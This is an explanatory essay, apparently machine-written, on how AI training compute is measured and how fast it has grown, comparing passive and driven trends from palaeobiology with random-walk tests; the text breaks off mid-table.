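# Direction, chance and physical limits in the growth of AI training runs

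## What the size of a training run is and how its growth is measured

The size of an AI training run, or its training compute, is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The largest run with a public estimate, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or about 1,600 times as many, according to the research institute Epoch AI. On a logarithmic scale, the growth between 2020 and 2025 is close to a straight line, which forecasters often extend to 2030 and beyond.

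How reliable such an extrapolation is depends on what caused the growth. Developers may consistently push towards larger runs, or they may vary the size of their runs with no common direction, so that new records occur by chance. Both may also happen at once. In any case, power, chips and money limit how large runs can get. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the size of a run means, how outsiders estimate it when the developer keeps it secret, and which models the published growth rates include.

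### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its output depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. During training, computers run a batch of text through the model, compare the predicted probabilities with the actual next tokens, work out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and make all those changes. They then repeat the process with the next batch.

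The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total count of these operations, whereas FLOP/s is the number performed per second.

For most language models a short formula gives the total:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens that the model processes in training. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find the corrections costs about twice as much, another 4N. That makes 6N operations for each of D tokens, and if the developer goes through the same text twice, both passes count. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

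6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula 6ND is an approximation, and it can overestimate the compute used to train a small model. *Estimation*, a documentation page for Epoch AI's database, goes layer by layer through the original Transformer of 2017, the ancestor of today's language models, and arrives at 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Putting the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens into 6ND gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from parameters in tables that the computer looks up without multiplying by them. In GPT-3, a much larger model, such tables hold well under one per cent of the parameters. Using the total parameter count can cause a larger error for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's blocks. For these models, N has to be the number of parameters that a token uses, which can be a small fraction of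 the advertised total.

A different route to C starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Chips lose time waiting for memory and for each other, and large runs typically reach 30–50%. Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train ImageGPT, an image model, from OpenAI's report that training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. A V100 can do 125 × 10¹² operations a second at 16-bit precision and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at a utilisation of 0.3 the run took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI reported neither the precision nor the utilisation, so Epoch assumed both. For that reason, Epoch prefers to count operations from N and D where it can.

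The European Commission (2025) describes the same two methods, one based on hardware and the other on architecture, in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes examples of both. One applies the formula 6ND to 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another converts 370,000 hours on H100 chips to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about one half.

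Neither formula specifies what counts as part of "the run". Epoch counts pretraining, the long first phase on general text, and the compute behind any existing model the developer built on. It records later fine-tuning separately and leaves out experiments and abandoned models. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that most of the compute companies use for research and development goes to work other than the final run.

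The boundary has also become harder to draw. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how developers used to put about a hundred times as much compute into pretraining as into post-training, the later phase that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning, but expanded post-training very quickly from late 2024. It also raises the question, which has no agreed answer, of whether the total for a small model trained on synthetic data should include the training of the large model that wrote the data. The article distinguishes the largest models from the best ones, which matters for every growth rate below. In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

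### The database and its gaps

Nearly all published growth rates draw on one source, the database described on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. By November 2026 it held over 3,700 models, the earliest from 1950. Many have no compute estimate. Analysts rarely use all the models that do, and the subset they choose considerably affects the growth rate they calculate.

The widest subset in common use consists of "notable" models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations (the threshold was 1,000 in 2024), over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result on a recognised test, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than a million dollars or one per cent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. This cost rule selects models partly by the quantity whose growth people want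 to measure. Its threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model, which pulls up the average of the set along with its largest member. Where a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch prefers the one with the most compute, which also skews the set toward larger models.

A narrower subset includes only the largest runs. Epoch AI's *AI Models* page defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute on the day of their release. For language models, Epoch has often used the top five instead. These definitions exclude small runs, so the upward slope of the resulting data needs careful interpretation.

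The database's coverage is also uneven. Of the 3,545 models it held in June 2026, 1,801 were language models from 2018 onwards, only 131 were language models from 2010 to 2018, and 215 were models of all kinds from before 2010. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on the same data, warns that the models were hand-picked and are not a complete census.

The more serious gap is in the data on the largest models. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models, so neither formula can be used. Epoch AI instead estimates the compute of such a model from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of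 the model being estimated. The final estimate is the median over all the tests. To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known compute figures one at a time and estimated them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

The method does not work for reasoning models, which do a lot of extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 entries. Eight have no compute figure, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine are labelled "high-precision", none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

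Even less is known about training runs in 2026. Epoch's summary of September 2026 still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known run. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and the only firm information about the run's size is that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports. The total cannot be calculated without the running time and utilisation. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly right for its generation at 16-bit precision, 100,000 chips running for 30 days at 30% utilisation would perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half of Grok 4's total. Running for 120 days at 50% would bring the total to 1.3 × 10²⁷, well above Grok 4's. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*,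 also suggests 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and perhaps for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but this is one writer's guess, not a figure from Epoch or a developer.

Epoch labels its estimates by their margin of error at 90% confidence. "Confident" records are accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" records to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" records to within a factor of 31. The range for a speculative record therefore spans about three orders of magnitude, which is more than four years of growth at the current pace. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because its figure rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the training duration.

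Errors of this kind do limited harm to an estimated growth rate if they go in both directions, but a shared bias can distort it. If every recent estimate were three times too high and the old ones were right, true growth of fourfold a year over five years would look like fivefold a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out a possible source of such bias. Estimates for the largest recent runs are mostly informal, and assumptions about other trends, such as gains in efficiency, may have influenced them. An estimator who uses a trend to fill in a missing value makes the data look more regular than they are.

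### From a straight line to a growth rate

On a linear chart of training compute since 2020, everything before the last year or two would lie flat along the bottom, so analysts plot the logarithm instead. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal ratios, so the step from 10²³ to 10²⁴ is as tall as the step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Each of these tenfold steps is one order of magnitude. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year appears as a straight line.

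The slope of the line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. Fivefold growth a year is a slope of log₁₀ 5, or 0.70. The doubling time is log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 divided by 0.699, which gives 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. At that pace, growing by an order of magnitude takes about 17 months. Growth from one record model to the next is less even. GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok-3, from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ and was the first model that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶. Growth between the two was almost exactly fivefold a year, but Grok 4 followed five months later and was barely larger.

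To use all the points and not just two, analysts fit a line by regression,

log₁₀ C = a + bt

where t is the release date in years and b the slope. The growth factor is then 10 to the power b. For the uncertainty Epoch uses the bootstrap: it draws a new sample of the same size from the list of models, allowing repeats, fits the line again, and does this a thousand times. The range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes is the 90% interval. It reflects the luck of which models happen to be on the list. It does not cover biases that the estimates share, or a badly chosen list.

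Epoch AI estimates on its *Trends in AI* page (November 2026 version) that training compute for frontier language models (top five) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Its summary of key findings gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That range makes a large difference over five years, when fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by almost 7,800. The estimate also relies more on the earlier part of the period, because so few figures are available for the newest runs. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. It is not publicly known whether any developer trained a model with that much compute.

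### How the answer has changed with the models included

The first widely read estimate, published in 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, was much higher. Using 15 systems, they found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Three years later, Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and found a doubling time of over two years for 2018 to 2020, because GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program of 2017.

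Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, attributed the disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. They collected 123 milestone systems and divided the history into three eras. From 1952 to 2010, based on only 19 systems, compute doubled every 21.3 months, or about 1.5-fold a year. That is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Around 2010 researchers took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and the doubling time fell to 5.7 months (72 systems, 4.3-fold a year). In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, large companies began a separate series of runs about a hundred times larger than ordinary ones. In this "large-scale era" compute doubled every 9.9 months (16 systems, 2.3-fold a year), while compute for ordinary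 models kept growing at its earlier rate.

The break around 2010 is clear in the data. The evidence for the large-scale era is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues chose its members by intuition, then found a statistical rule that matched their choices, and they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible. In a variant of the analysis with 19 large systems, the doubling time could be anywhere from 7.9 to 25.6 months. Models also vary widely around the trend lines. Across all models from 2016 to 2022, release date accounts for only a third of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

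With 333 estimates to work from, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI repeated the exercise in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024). They fitted the same kind of line to one subset after another:

| Models included | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top ten at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
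| Top ten at release | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Large for their time (2022 definition) | from 2010 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's own top models | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |

These are 90% intervals, though Sevilla and Roldán label the one for the top ten language models as 90% in one place and 80% in another.

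The "top ten at release" and "large for their time" rows are both meant to isolate the biggest models, over the same years and from the same database, but the first shows 5.3-fold growth and the second 3.7-fold, and their intervals do not overlap. The second row uses the 2022 definition, which admits any model sufficiently far above the average of its two-year window, so it includes more models with low compute. The number of models in the top group makes little difference to the growth rate. Sevilla and Roldán found growth between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold for every group size from the top five to the top twenty.

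The 9.5-fold figure for language models reflects a period of catching up. They started far below the largest systems of other kinds, caught up around 2020, and then grew about fivefold a year. Because this catching up can happen only once, the faster rate is a poor guide to future growth. Single models can also change the estimated growth rate. In the two-speed fit for the top ten, growth slows around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and to 3.3-fold with them.

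As a rough check, Sevilla and Roldán also projected the size of the largest model forward from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2023, and fivefold gives 8 × 10²⁵. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁵. The match is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, because the growth rates come from data that include Gemini Ultra. The data available in mid-2020 would have given annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for the top ten. Projected to December 2023, those rates give about 2 × 10²⁵ and nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which differ by a factor of fifteen.

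More recent figures vary in the same way. Epoch AI has since estimated that the training compute of notable models grew 4.4-fold a year from 2010. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line through twelve "representative" models from 2012 to 2026 and gets 3.5-fold, although its first and last points, 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, alone imply about 4.7-fold. With only a dozen hand-picked models, the ones in the middle can change the fitted rate that much.

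It is still fair to say that the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2018, and the best current estimate for the top five language models since 2020 is fivefold a year. But a regression will fit a rising line to any set of points that ends higher than it began. Developers would produce such a line if each made every new model several times larger than the last. The line could also rise if developers varied the size of their runs in both directions and analysts kept only the ten largest, or if newcomers entered near the top while small projects dropped off the list. Distinguishing among these and other possible explanations for the line Epoch observes requires evidence besides its slope.

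## What it means for a trend to be directed or due to chance

Palaeontologists faced this difficulty with Cope's rule, the pattern in which later species in many groups of animals are on average larger than earlier ones. Natural selection can produce this pattern if it favours large bodies, but in the 1970s palaeontologists began to show that the pattern can also appear without selection for size. Their concepts apply to any quantity that varies among things with ancestors. This includes the size of AI models, since a developer usually builds a new model as the successor of an old one and makes it larger or smaller.

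### Driven and passive trends

The usual terms, "driven" and "passive", come from the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea. *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation* (Mix, 2022) quotes his 1994 definition. In a driven trend, the average rises because a force acts on lineages across the whole range of sizes. The force may appear as a bias in the direction of change, so that small, medium and large species all tend to have larger descendants. In a passive trend, the average rises without such a general bias, because something blocks change in one direction in a limited part of the range, usually at the bottom.

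Gregory's review *Evolutionary Trends* (2008) illustrates the passive case with an imaginary group of animals. The ancestor is close to the smallest size at which such an animal can live. Its descendants evolve to be larger or smaller, but those that shrink soon reach the limit, while those that grow have plenty of room. The largest species therefore get larger and raise the average size, while the smallest stay about the size of the ancestor.

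Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Trends as changes in variance*, a 1988 address, that this mistake is common. People look at the extreme members of a group, or at its average, and see one thing making progress when the amount of variation has changed. One of his examples was the planktonic foraminifera, single-celled, shelled organisms that float in the sea. Cope's rule appears three times in their history, and Gould attributed it each time to a growing number of species descended from a few small founders. His other example was the disappearance of baseball batters who average .400 (four hits in ten attempts). According to Gould, the standard of play rose and the gap between the best and the worst batters narrowed from both sides, so nobody stands that far above the rest any more.

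The largest training run of a year is an extreme value of the same kind, so we cannot tell from its growth alone whether the other runs grew too. The early history of neural networks also resembles that of Gould's foraminifera. The first networks were small because computers were slow, and a group that starts near the minimum size can spread mostly toward larger sizes.

McShea and Brandon (2010) go further in *Biology's First Law*, arguing that variation tends to increase even without selection or any other force, because offspring differ from their parents and the differences accumulate. They treat growing variety as the default, so biologists need a special explanation only when it fails to grow. On this view, a widening gap between the smallest and largest training runs would be unremarkable.

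### A coin-toss model of growth

A simple example shows how to measure the difference between direction and chance. Suppose a developer sets the size of each new model by tossing a coin. Heads makes it three times as large as its parent, and tails makes it a third as large. No model can be smaller than the first one, so a model at that size always has a larger successor. We can measure size in steps, each a factor of three.

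After one generation the lineage is one step up. After two it is equally likely to be back at the start or two steps up, which averages one step. After three it is one step up with a chance of three in four and three steps up with a chance of one in four, which averages one and a half. For a long series of n generations, the average approaches

√(2n/π) ≈ 0.8 √n

The table compares the average rise, in steps, for a coin with a lower bound, the same coin without one, and a developer who triples the size every time.

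| Generations | Coin toss, no lower bound | Coin toss with lower bound | Threefold growth every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 25 | 0 | 4.0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.0 | 100 |
| 400 | 0 | 16.0 | 400 |

Four steps amount to 81-fold growth and eight to about 6,600-fold. (If tails at the lower bound left the size unchanged, the averages would be about half a step lower.) The coin is fair, so the bound causes all of the average rise. Without the bound, the average would stay at zero, though individual lineages would still wander. As Mix notes, the variance of such a walk grows in proportion to time, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, reaching about five steps after 25 generations and ten after 100.

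The square root also makes the growth curve flatten on a logarithmic chart, because the first four steps take 25 generations on average and the next four take 75. Steady fivefold growth a year gives a straight line. The 1,600-fold increase from GPT-3 to Grok 4 is 6.7 steps, and a coin-tossed lineage would need about 70 generations to rise that far on average. No developer trains 70 successive flagship models in five years. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because GPT-3 and Grok 4 come from different developers, and the largest model among many random lineages grows faster than a typical single lineage.

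All these averages are averages of logarithms. If one averages the sizes themselves, the coin toss gives growth even without a lower bound. From a size of 81, heads adds 162 and tails takes away only 54, so each toss multiplies the expected size by

(3 + ⅓) / 2 = 1.67

After 25 generations the expected size is about 350,000 times the original, although exactly half of all lineages are smaller than when they began. About three quarters of that average comes from the eight in every 100,000 lineages that get at least 22 heads. Average training compute in FLOP could therefore rise exponentially even if nothing were driving training runs to get larger, which is another reason to work with logarithms.

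### The example of fossil horses

Horses used to be the standard illustration of steady growth in evolution. Textbooks and museums showed a row of animals, each larger than the last, from *Hyracotherium* (also called *Eohippus*) to the modern horse. National Geographic's *Horse Evolution Followed Twisty Trail, Study Says* rejects the popular account that horses started at the size of small dogs and grew progressively bigger.

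Much of the evidence comes from a 1986 paper by the palaeontologist Bruce MacFadden, *Fossil horses from “Eohippus” (Hyracotherium) to Equus*. He estimated the body mass of 40 extinct species from their teeth and bones, based on how such measurements relate to body mass in living horses. From about 57 to 25 million years ago, horses weighed between 25 and 50 kg and hardly changed. Over the next 15 million years, their weights spread out to between 75 and 400 kg. The largest wild species, *Equus scotti*, reached about 500 kg in the middle of the last ice ages. Five of the 24 lineages he studied became smaller.

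Gregory's *Evolutionary Trends* interprets the growth in horses' average size over the last 25 million years as a widening of the group's range of sizes, because the growth did not occur in every lineage. Shoemaker and Clauset tested that idea in a conference paper, *Body Mass Evolution and Diversification within the Equidae Family*, using an equation from physics. Clauset and Redner had applied the equation to mammals in general in *Evolutionary Model of Species Body Mass Diversification* (2008). It treats species as particles that spread out along a scale of body mass but cannot fall below a minimum size, and whose risk of extinction rises as they get larger. Applied to horse fossils from the past 56 million years, the equation matched a steady expansion away from a minimum of 20 kg. Shoemaker and Clauset attributed 90% of the tenfold increase in the size of the largest horses in the early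 Miocene, around 20 million years ago, to this kind of spreading. Their full paper, *Body mass evolution and diversification within horses (family Equidae)* (2013), covers a nearly 60-fold rise in maximum mass and attributes over 90% of the change in the range of sizes to spreading alone.

The rival explanation in both papers was competition, the idea that horses came to differ in size because there were more species and each needed its own way of living. The 90% figure therefore compares spreading with the growing number of species, not with a shared push towards large bodies. MacFadden's count is more informative about such a push. If each of his 24 lineages had been as likely to shrink as to grow, the chance of five or fewer shrinking would have been about 1 in 300. This calculation calls for caution because related lineages are not independent, lineages near the minimum had little room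 to shrink, and some of the other 19 may have barely changed. The two results are compatible. Spreading from a lower bound is enough to produce large horses, and the lineages that MacFadden followed may also have had a bias towards growth.

Extinction can also make a trend look directed. Shoemaker and Clauset found that when the number of horse species fell in the late Miocene, the losses were concentrated among the smallest. Such losses raise a group's average size even if no lineage grows. Only the genus *Equus* survives today, and a line traced back from it passes through the ancestors of large animals. If the dwarf horse *Nannippus* had been the sole survivor, the same fossils would hardly have suggested a trend towards large size. A line from GPT-3 to Grok 4 has the same weakness, because both models were selected for being the largest of their time.

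Gina Gould and Bruce MacFadden (2004) argue that without a family tree, it is difficult or impossible to tell growth that occurs in a single species from growth that continues along a line of descent. They make the same argument about shrinking.

A bias can even point the opposite way from the trend. *Distinguishing Passive and Driven Trait Evolution in the presence of Boundaries* (2025) fits a model with both biased and unbiased change to the body masses of living mammals. It finds a bias towards smaller bodies, but spreading from a lower limit outweighs it, so the average and the maximum still rise. The coin-toss model behaves the same way if the coin lands heads only 45% of the time. The average still climbs, then settles about five steps above the starting size, or roughly 240 times as large. If a group began near its lower bound, an upward trend is therefore weak evidence of an upward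 bias.

### What "random" and "drift" mean

A coin toss can be a sensible model of evolution, or even of a company that spends billions of dollars on a training run, because a process can have a direction at each step and still be random over longer periods. In 1973 David Raup, Stephen Jay Gould and two colleagues simulated the birth and death of species by chance and obtained family trees similar to real ones. Mix points out that their model included natural selection in every generation and only let its direction vary at random over longer periods.

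Raup later said of his use of a random process: "We either cannot know or do not choose to know the actual deterministic basis". His example was extinction. Every animal dies of a particular cause, but a biologist who studies thousands of species can treat the extinction of any one of them as chance. A model that is "random" in this sense leaves out the individual causes, even though they exist.

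Such a model can be useful despite what it omits. The model in *Evolutionary Model of Species Body Mass Diversification* leaves out how many individuals each species has and reduces many biological processes to two parameters. It still gives an estimate that mammals began to diversify in body size at least 75 million years ago, close to some estimates from genetic data. The paper describes this use of the model as a proof of concept.

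The same reasoning applies to training runs. One run may be smaller than the last because a data centre opened late, and another larger because an investor came forward. OpenAI had reasons for using less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Even though every decision was deliberate, a coin toss describes the combined effect of such reasons if they push sizes up about as often as down and one case is little help in predicting the next. A coin toss does not describe their effect if most of them push sizes up.

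"Drift" causes more trouble, because two fields use it for opposite things. Mix discusses an equation that biologists use for a trait x that changes over time:

dx = a(θ − x) dt + σ dB

In the first term, θ is the value that selection favours and a is the strength of the pull towards it. The second term adds random fluctuations of size σ. Biologists call the effect of the second term drift, whereas statisticians call the first term drift and the second diffusion. So "there is strong drift in training compute" could mean that the growth is largely accidental or largely systematic.

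Neutral drift is the accumulated effect of random steps that are as likely to go down as up. The directional term is the average step. If each step has average m and random variation s, then after n steps the directional term has contributed mn and neutral drift typically s√n. Over a short series, neutral drift can easily be the larger of the two. If m is not zero, the directional contribution always becomes larger eventually, because it grows with n rather than √n.

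### Evidence of change and evidence of direction

Mix separates two claims that people often combine when they say something shows a trend. A minimal trend is a change too large to be sampling error, which for fossils includes chance in which bones survive and which ones collectors notice. A directed trend is a change too large to be either sampling error or neutral drift. Every directed trend is also a minimal one, but a minimal trend may be only the path a random walk happened to take.

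Training compute clearly shows a minimal trend. GPT-3's figure follows from published numbers, and even if the estimate for Grok 4 were thirty times too high, the record would still have grown about fiftyfold. Whether the trend is directed depends on how far neutral drift could have carried the sizes in the same time. Judging that requires a formal test against a null model, and the answer depends on which null model is used. Mix cites Fred Bookstein, a statistician who worked on these tests in the 1980s, for the point that a rate of evolution is a property of the mathematical model, not of the data. "Fivefold a year" is likewise the slope of a fitted line. If the sizes had followed an unbiased walk, there would be no underlying rate for the slope to estimate.

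The strength of the evidence that a trend is directed also differs from the strength of the push behind it. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time has a weak bias, but after 1,000 tosses it will typically have produced about 100 more heads than tails, which is more than three times the standard deviation for a fair coin. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has a strong bias, but five heads in a row would be weak evidence of it, because a fair coin does the same in one of every 32 attempts on average. Series of AI models are short, so a strong push among developers could easily go undetected in any one company's record.

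Mix objects to McShea's terms for a related reason. Calling a trend "driven" or "passive" makes a claim about its causes, but researchers often have evidence only of a pattern. Mix also finds "passive" misleading, since extinctions and changes of climate actively alter lineages. For Mix, the important question is whether the changes are consistently biased in one direction. Mix still considers the distinction valuable where the evidence can support it.

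The objection is fair, but it applies less to training runs than to fossils, because developers leave budgets, contracts and public statements, and some of their employees explain how they chose the size of a run. The terms also do little harm if "driven" means only that most lineages are biased in the same direction, whatever the cause.

### Trends at different levels

The same data can show a driven trend at one level and a passive trend at another. *Evolutionary Trends* gives a diagram of each combination, based on later work by McShea. In the first, the smallest members of the whole group become larger over time, which points to a driven trend, but within each branch sizes only spread upwards from that branch's own minimum. In the second, every branch has a clear direction, some up and others down, but the group as a whole spreads away from its lower limit, so its trend is passive.

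The AI industry as a whole could show a different trend from the companies in it. Suppose each new company starts with a larger first model than earlier companies did, because chips have become cheaper, and then varies its model sizes without any direction. The industry would show a driven trend that no individual company shows. Or suppose some companies make each flagship larger than the last, while others make each model smaller so that it can run on a phone. The industry would then have no direction, even though each company has a firm one.

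*Cope's Rule in a modular organism* reports directional evolution "without an overarching macroevolutionary trend" in cheilostomes, sea animals that live in colonies of tiny individuals called zooids. The two earliest known species had zooids larger than the average for the following 150 million years, which counts against explaining increases in zooid size as spread from a small ancestor. The paper also names two other ways the average size of a group can grow. Selection can favour larger individuals within a species, or large species can split into new ones more often and die out less often than small species. Something like the second could happen among AI developers, since average model size would rise if developers with small models gave up more often than those with large ones.

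For these reasons, a claim that "training compute shows a driven trend" needs to specify which models it covers. The answer could differ between the top ten runs, all notable models and one company's successive flagships.

### Why the distinction matters for forecasts

In a driven trend, the bias acts on large members of the group as well as small ones, so it is reasonable to expect the largest to grow further, which is not a reasonable expectation in a passive trend. McShea's example was primate intelligence. If most primate lineages have been under pressure to become more intelligent, humans can expect to become more intelligent too. If the average rose only because intelligence could not fall below some minimum, a species far above that minimum, such as ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

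In the coin-toss model, a straight-line forecast can be far too high. If a lineage is eight steps up after 100 generations, a straight line through its start and its present size predicts two more steps in the next 25 generations. The true expectation is about a quarter of a step, because the lower bound is now too far away to have much effect. A developer who triples the size every time will add 25 steps. A passive trend does allow a forecast for the group as a whole, since the range will probably go on widening, but it is little help in predicting the next model from whoever holds the record.

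A bias may also act mainly on smaller training runs, as it did while language models were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. Forecasts for the largest runs therefore need evidence about runs that were already large.

Even a driven trend can be extrapolated only while the push lasts and there is room to grow. *Distinguishing Passive and Driven Trait Evolution in the presence of Boundaries* also examined two groups of shelled sea animals, bivalves and brachiopods. Both evolved consistently towards larger sizes, and modern members of both appear to have reached an upper limit. In brachiopods, the mass extinction at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, abruptly changed the pattern of evolution in a way that no curve fitted to earlier brachiopods would have predicted.

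## Testing a series of training runs against a random walk

The standard null model for a series of sizes is a random walk, of which the coin toss is the simplest form. Training runs do not grow or shrink by a fixed factor, so the model should allow steps of any size:

X(t+1) = X(t) + m + e

Here X(t) is the base-10 logarithm of training compute at step t, m is the directional term, and e is a random shock. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s. If each step is half a year and compute grows fivefold a year, m is about 0.35. A typical step then multiplies compute by 2.2, and if s is 0.4, about two-thirds of steps multiply it by between 0.89 (an 11% fall) and 5.6.

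If m is zero, only neutral drift remains, and the typical distance from the start after n steps is s√n. With s = 0.4 and n = 12, that distance is 1.39 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 24 in either direction.

Only m determines whether a series is directional. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026), which applies the same model to human fossils, points out that small steps biased one way make a series directional, while large steps that cancel out do not. A directional series need not rise at every step. With the values above and a continuous walk, compute would be lower than at the previous reading 36% of the time if read monthly, 19% if read half-yearly and 11% if read yearly. A single run smaller than the one before it is therefore weak evidence against a push towards larger runs.

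### Bookstein's excursion test

Bookstein (1987), in *Random walk and the existence of evolutionary rates*, warned that unbiased walks reproduce the jumps, trends and irregular cycles that palaeontologists find so striking in fossils. His test measures how far a series strays from its starting point and divides by the distance that chance would typically produce:

R = largest distance from X(0) / (s√n)

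The test uses the largest distance because researchers tend to examine a series after noticing that it has changed. Mix explains that the fair comparison is then with the most extreme point of a random walk, not its average position, which is zero. In a long unbiased walk, R averages about 1.25.

The cut-offs follow from the mathematics of Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with very many small steps. The chance that such a walk rises above a given level at some point is twice the chance that it ends above it. Counting both directions doubles this again. A normal distribution has 1.25% of its area above 2.24, so R exceeds 2.24 in about 5% of unbiased walks. At the other end, the chance that R stays below a small value c is approximately

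(4/π) × exp(−π² / 8c²)

which is 5.1% for c = 0.62. An R above 2.24 therefore suggests direction, and an R below 0.62 suggests stasis, meaning that something holds the series near one value. Mix gives a much wider range, from 0.08 to 6, for a significance level of 0.1% at each end. The Brownian formulas put that range at 0.42 to 3.5, so anyone using the wider one is applying a far stricter test than the stated level implies.

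These formulas are less reliable for short series, because a walk with few steps has fewer chances to reach an extreme. With 12 normally distributed steps, an unbiased walk exceeds 2.24 only about 3% of the time but stays below 0.62 about one time in six, so the cut-off for direction is slightly too strict and the cut-off for stasis is far too lenient.

Bookstein applied his method to *Globorotalia tumida*, a planktonic foraminifer whose fossils other researchers had interpreted as showing sudden directed change. He found the data consistent with an unbiased random walk that moved at different speeds in four successive periods. This does not prove that the change was undirected, and Bookstein acknowledged that the test has low power, meaning it often fails to detect a real direction.

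A related method, from the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich, uses changes measured over many intervals. It divides each change by the time it took and plots the logarithm of this rate against the logarithm of the interval. In an unbiased walk, change grows with the square root of time, so the slope is −0.5. Steady directed change has the same rate over any interval and gives a slope of 0, while stasis gives a slope near −1. (Mix mistakenly reverses the slopes for directed change and stasis.) Sheets and Mitchell class this method with Bookstein's because both compare the observed amount of change with what a random walk would produce. A runs test instead uses the order of the steps.

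### The test applied to training compute

Nobody appears to have published such a test on training compute. The published analyses fit lines and report slopes, which assumes there is a rate to estimate. The calculation below shows what a test would require, but one of its main inputs is a guess, so the result is not a finding.

Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly 10,000-fold rise since 2020 amounts to four orders of magnitude. Suppose that this took 12 half-yearly steps and that s is 0.4, which means that chance typically multiplies or divides compute by 2.5 in half a year. Then

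R = 4 / (0.4 × √12) = 2.9

An unbiased walk would stray that far less than 1% of the time. But the result depends heavily on s and n, as the values of R for the same 10,000-fold rise show:

| Spread per step, s | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (a factor of 1.6) | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
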